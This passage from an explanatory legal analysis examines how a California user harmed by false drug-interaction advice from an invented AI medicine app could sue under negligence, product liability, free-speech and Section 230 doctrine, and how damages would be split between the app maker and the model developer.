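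Open release also makes some harms harder to trace. A hosted service can keep logs that show which model was used in a cyberattack, while someone who runs downloaded weights may leave no such record. Ramakrishnan notes that this could give a developer a perverse incentive to choose open release, the riskier option. The problem is smaller for commercial apps because the integrator usually knows which model it used.

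### The medicine-advice claim in the United States

Suppose the invented app gives a user in California the same false assurance about two drugs, and the user needs hospital treatment. The user could make several claims against the company.

| Claim | What the user must show | How the published warnings help |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The app was less safe than consumers expect, or its design caused the harm and the company can't justify the risk | They show that the company could have foreseen the need for a safer design |
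| Failure to warn | The risk was known or knowable, and the missing warning caused the injury | They show that the risk was known |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | They show what a careful company would have tested and corrected |

Negligence is the safest claim for a plaintiff because it does not depend on whether a court treats the app as a product. The argument is the same as in a German fault-based claim. A line telling users to ask a pharmacist might weaken the failure-to-warn claim, but it would not show that the company had tested the app.

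The user must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. This can be difficult if the user argues only that the company should have tested more, since nobody knows what the extra tests would have revealed. Here, the user can show that checking a drug database would have stopped the answer. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often require less proof of causation when a careless act increased the chance of the kind of accident that happened.

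Ramakrishnan also proposes letting a jury infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, without separate evidence of poor testing. That would help users who can't afford experts, but it is not settled law. A user who lost only money or suffered only distress would have a harder case, because negligence law covers those losses in fewer situations than physical injury.

### Free speech and platform immunity

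The company might argue that the First Amendment protects the app's answers. The defendants in *Garcia* made this their main defence. Judge Conway accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company therefore can't rely on *Garcia* to end the case early, although another judge might disagree with Conway.

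An older case offers it more support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software might be similar to the charts when it fails to produce its intended result.

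The medicine app is more like a chart than an encyclopedia, for the same reason that it is more like a smoke alarm than a newspaper under the EU Directive. The user should also focus on the missing checks and the missing database, because Conway's distinction favours claims about design over claims about words. Free speech is still the company's most serious defence, because the defect is hard to separate from the false sentence.

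Section 230, a federal law of 1996, is less likely to help the company. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Here, the company's own product generated the answer to the user's question. The model's developer supplied weights, not a statement about these two drugs, which weakens any argument that the developer was the source.

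Social media companies can make a better Section 230 argument than the medicine app's builder can, because they display other people's posts and the app does not. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta used this argument to challenge a verdict that it and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Meta claimed that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms.

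Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. The court treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) regards this as a serious loss. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that both large and small services will face longer and more expensive lawsuits.

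The company's terms could be a bigger obstacle for the user. American courts generally don't let a seller use a disclaimer to escape product liability for personal injury, but they often enforce clauses that send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury and usually no published ruling.

### Who pays

Suppose the user's losses match those in the German example, with $15,000 for treatment and lost wages and $25,000 for pain and suffering. If the user wins a negligence claim under California law, each company at fault is responsible for all the financial losses, but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the medicine company and 20% to the model's developer, the medicine company could owe up to $35,000, made up of the full $15,000 in financial losses and $20,000 for pain and suffering. The user could recover the remaining $5,000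 only from the developer.

A developer that tested its model, reported that it invented facts and advised against medical use would have a good argument that it was not at fault. If that argument succeeded, the company would owe the full $40,000. The developer's position would be weaker if it had hidden its test results or helped design the app. The injured user might also struggle to collect from a research group with little money or a developer abroad.
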